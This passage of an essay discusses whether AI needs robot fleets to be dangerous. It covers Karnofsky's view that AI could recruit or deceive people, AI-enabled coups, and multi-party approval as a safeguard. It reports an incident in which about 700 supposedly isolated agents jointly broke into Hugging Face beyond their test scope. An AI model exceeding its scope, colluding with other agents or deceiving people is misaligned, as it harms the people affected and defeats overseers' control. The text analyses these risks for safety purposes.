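The philanthropist and writer Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems wouldn't need bodies to be dangerous, because they could recruit people to act for them, for example by paying or deceiving them. If he is right, the need for human labour constrains AI systems less than the physical-independence argument assumes, and waiting for large robot fleets before worrying would be a mistake.

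In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. This is strong evidence that software agents can act together to exceed their assigned scope.

The agents in the breach worked entirely on computers, where a failed attempt usually breaks nothing and they can quickly try again. A robot fleet would also need reliable movement, power and repairs. The breach tested none of these, so it doesn't show that the agents could run a fleet. It supports Karnofsky's concern more than the argument about robots.

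Cotra also describes how a very capable AI might do without large robots by directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to put a very low probability on this, while Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop, and current robot fleets provide no evidence for either view.

### Control by a company or a state

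A fleet could be dangerous even if its AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. If machines produced the wealth and did the fighting, every state could become like one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar made a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Soldiers and officials can refuse to help someone seize power illegally, but AI systems built to obey one leader might not. This danger seems nearer than complete physical independence, because a ruler could keep millions of miners, engineers and repair workers and need only replace the people most likely to refuse.

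Fast growth could also concentrate power in one country. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. At that rate, a country with a quarter of the world's output would overtake all the others combined in log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 years if their output stayed constant. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial race.

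Many of the usual defences against intruders don't prevent misuse by a fleet's owner, because the company or government that gives the orders also holds the keys. A valid digital signature on a command doesn't show that the owner has a right to give it. Requiring several independent bodies to approve major updates would help more, because one executive or general couldn't then redirect the fleet alone, and neither could an AI that had gained access to only one body's keys.
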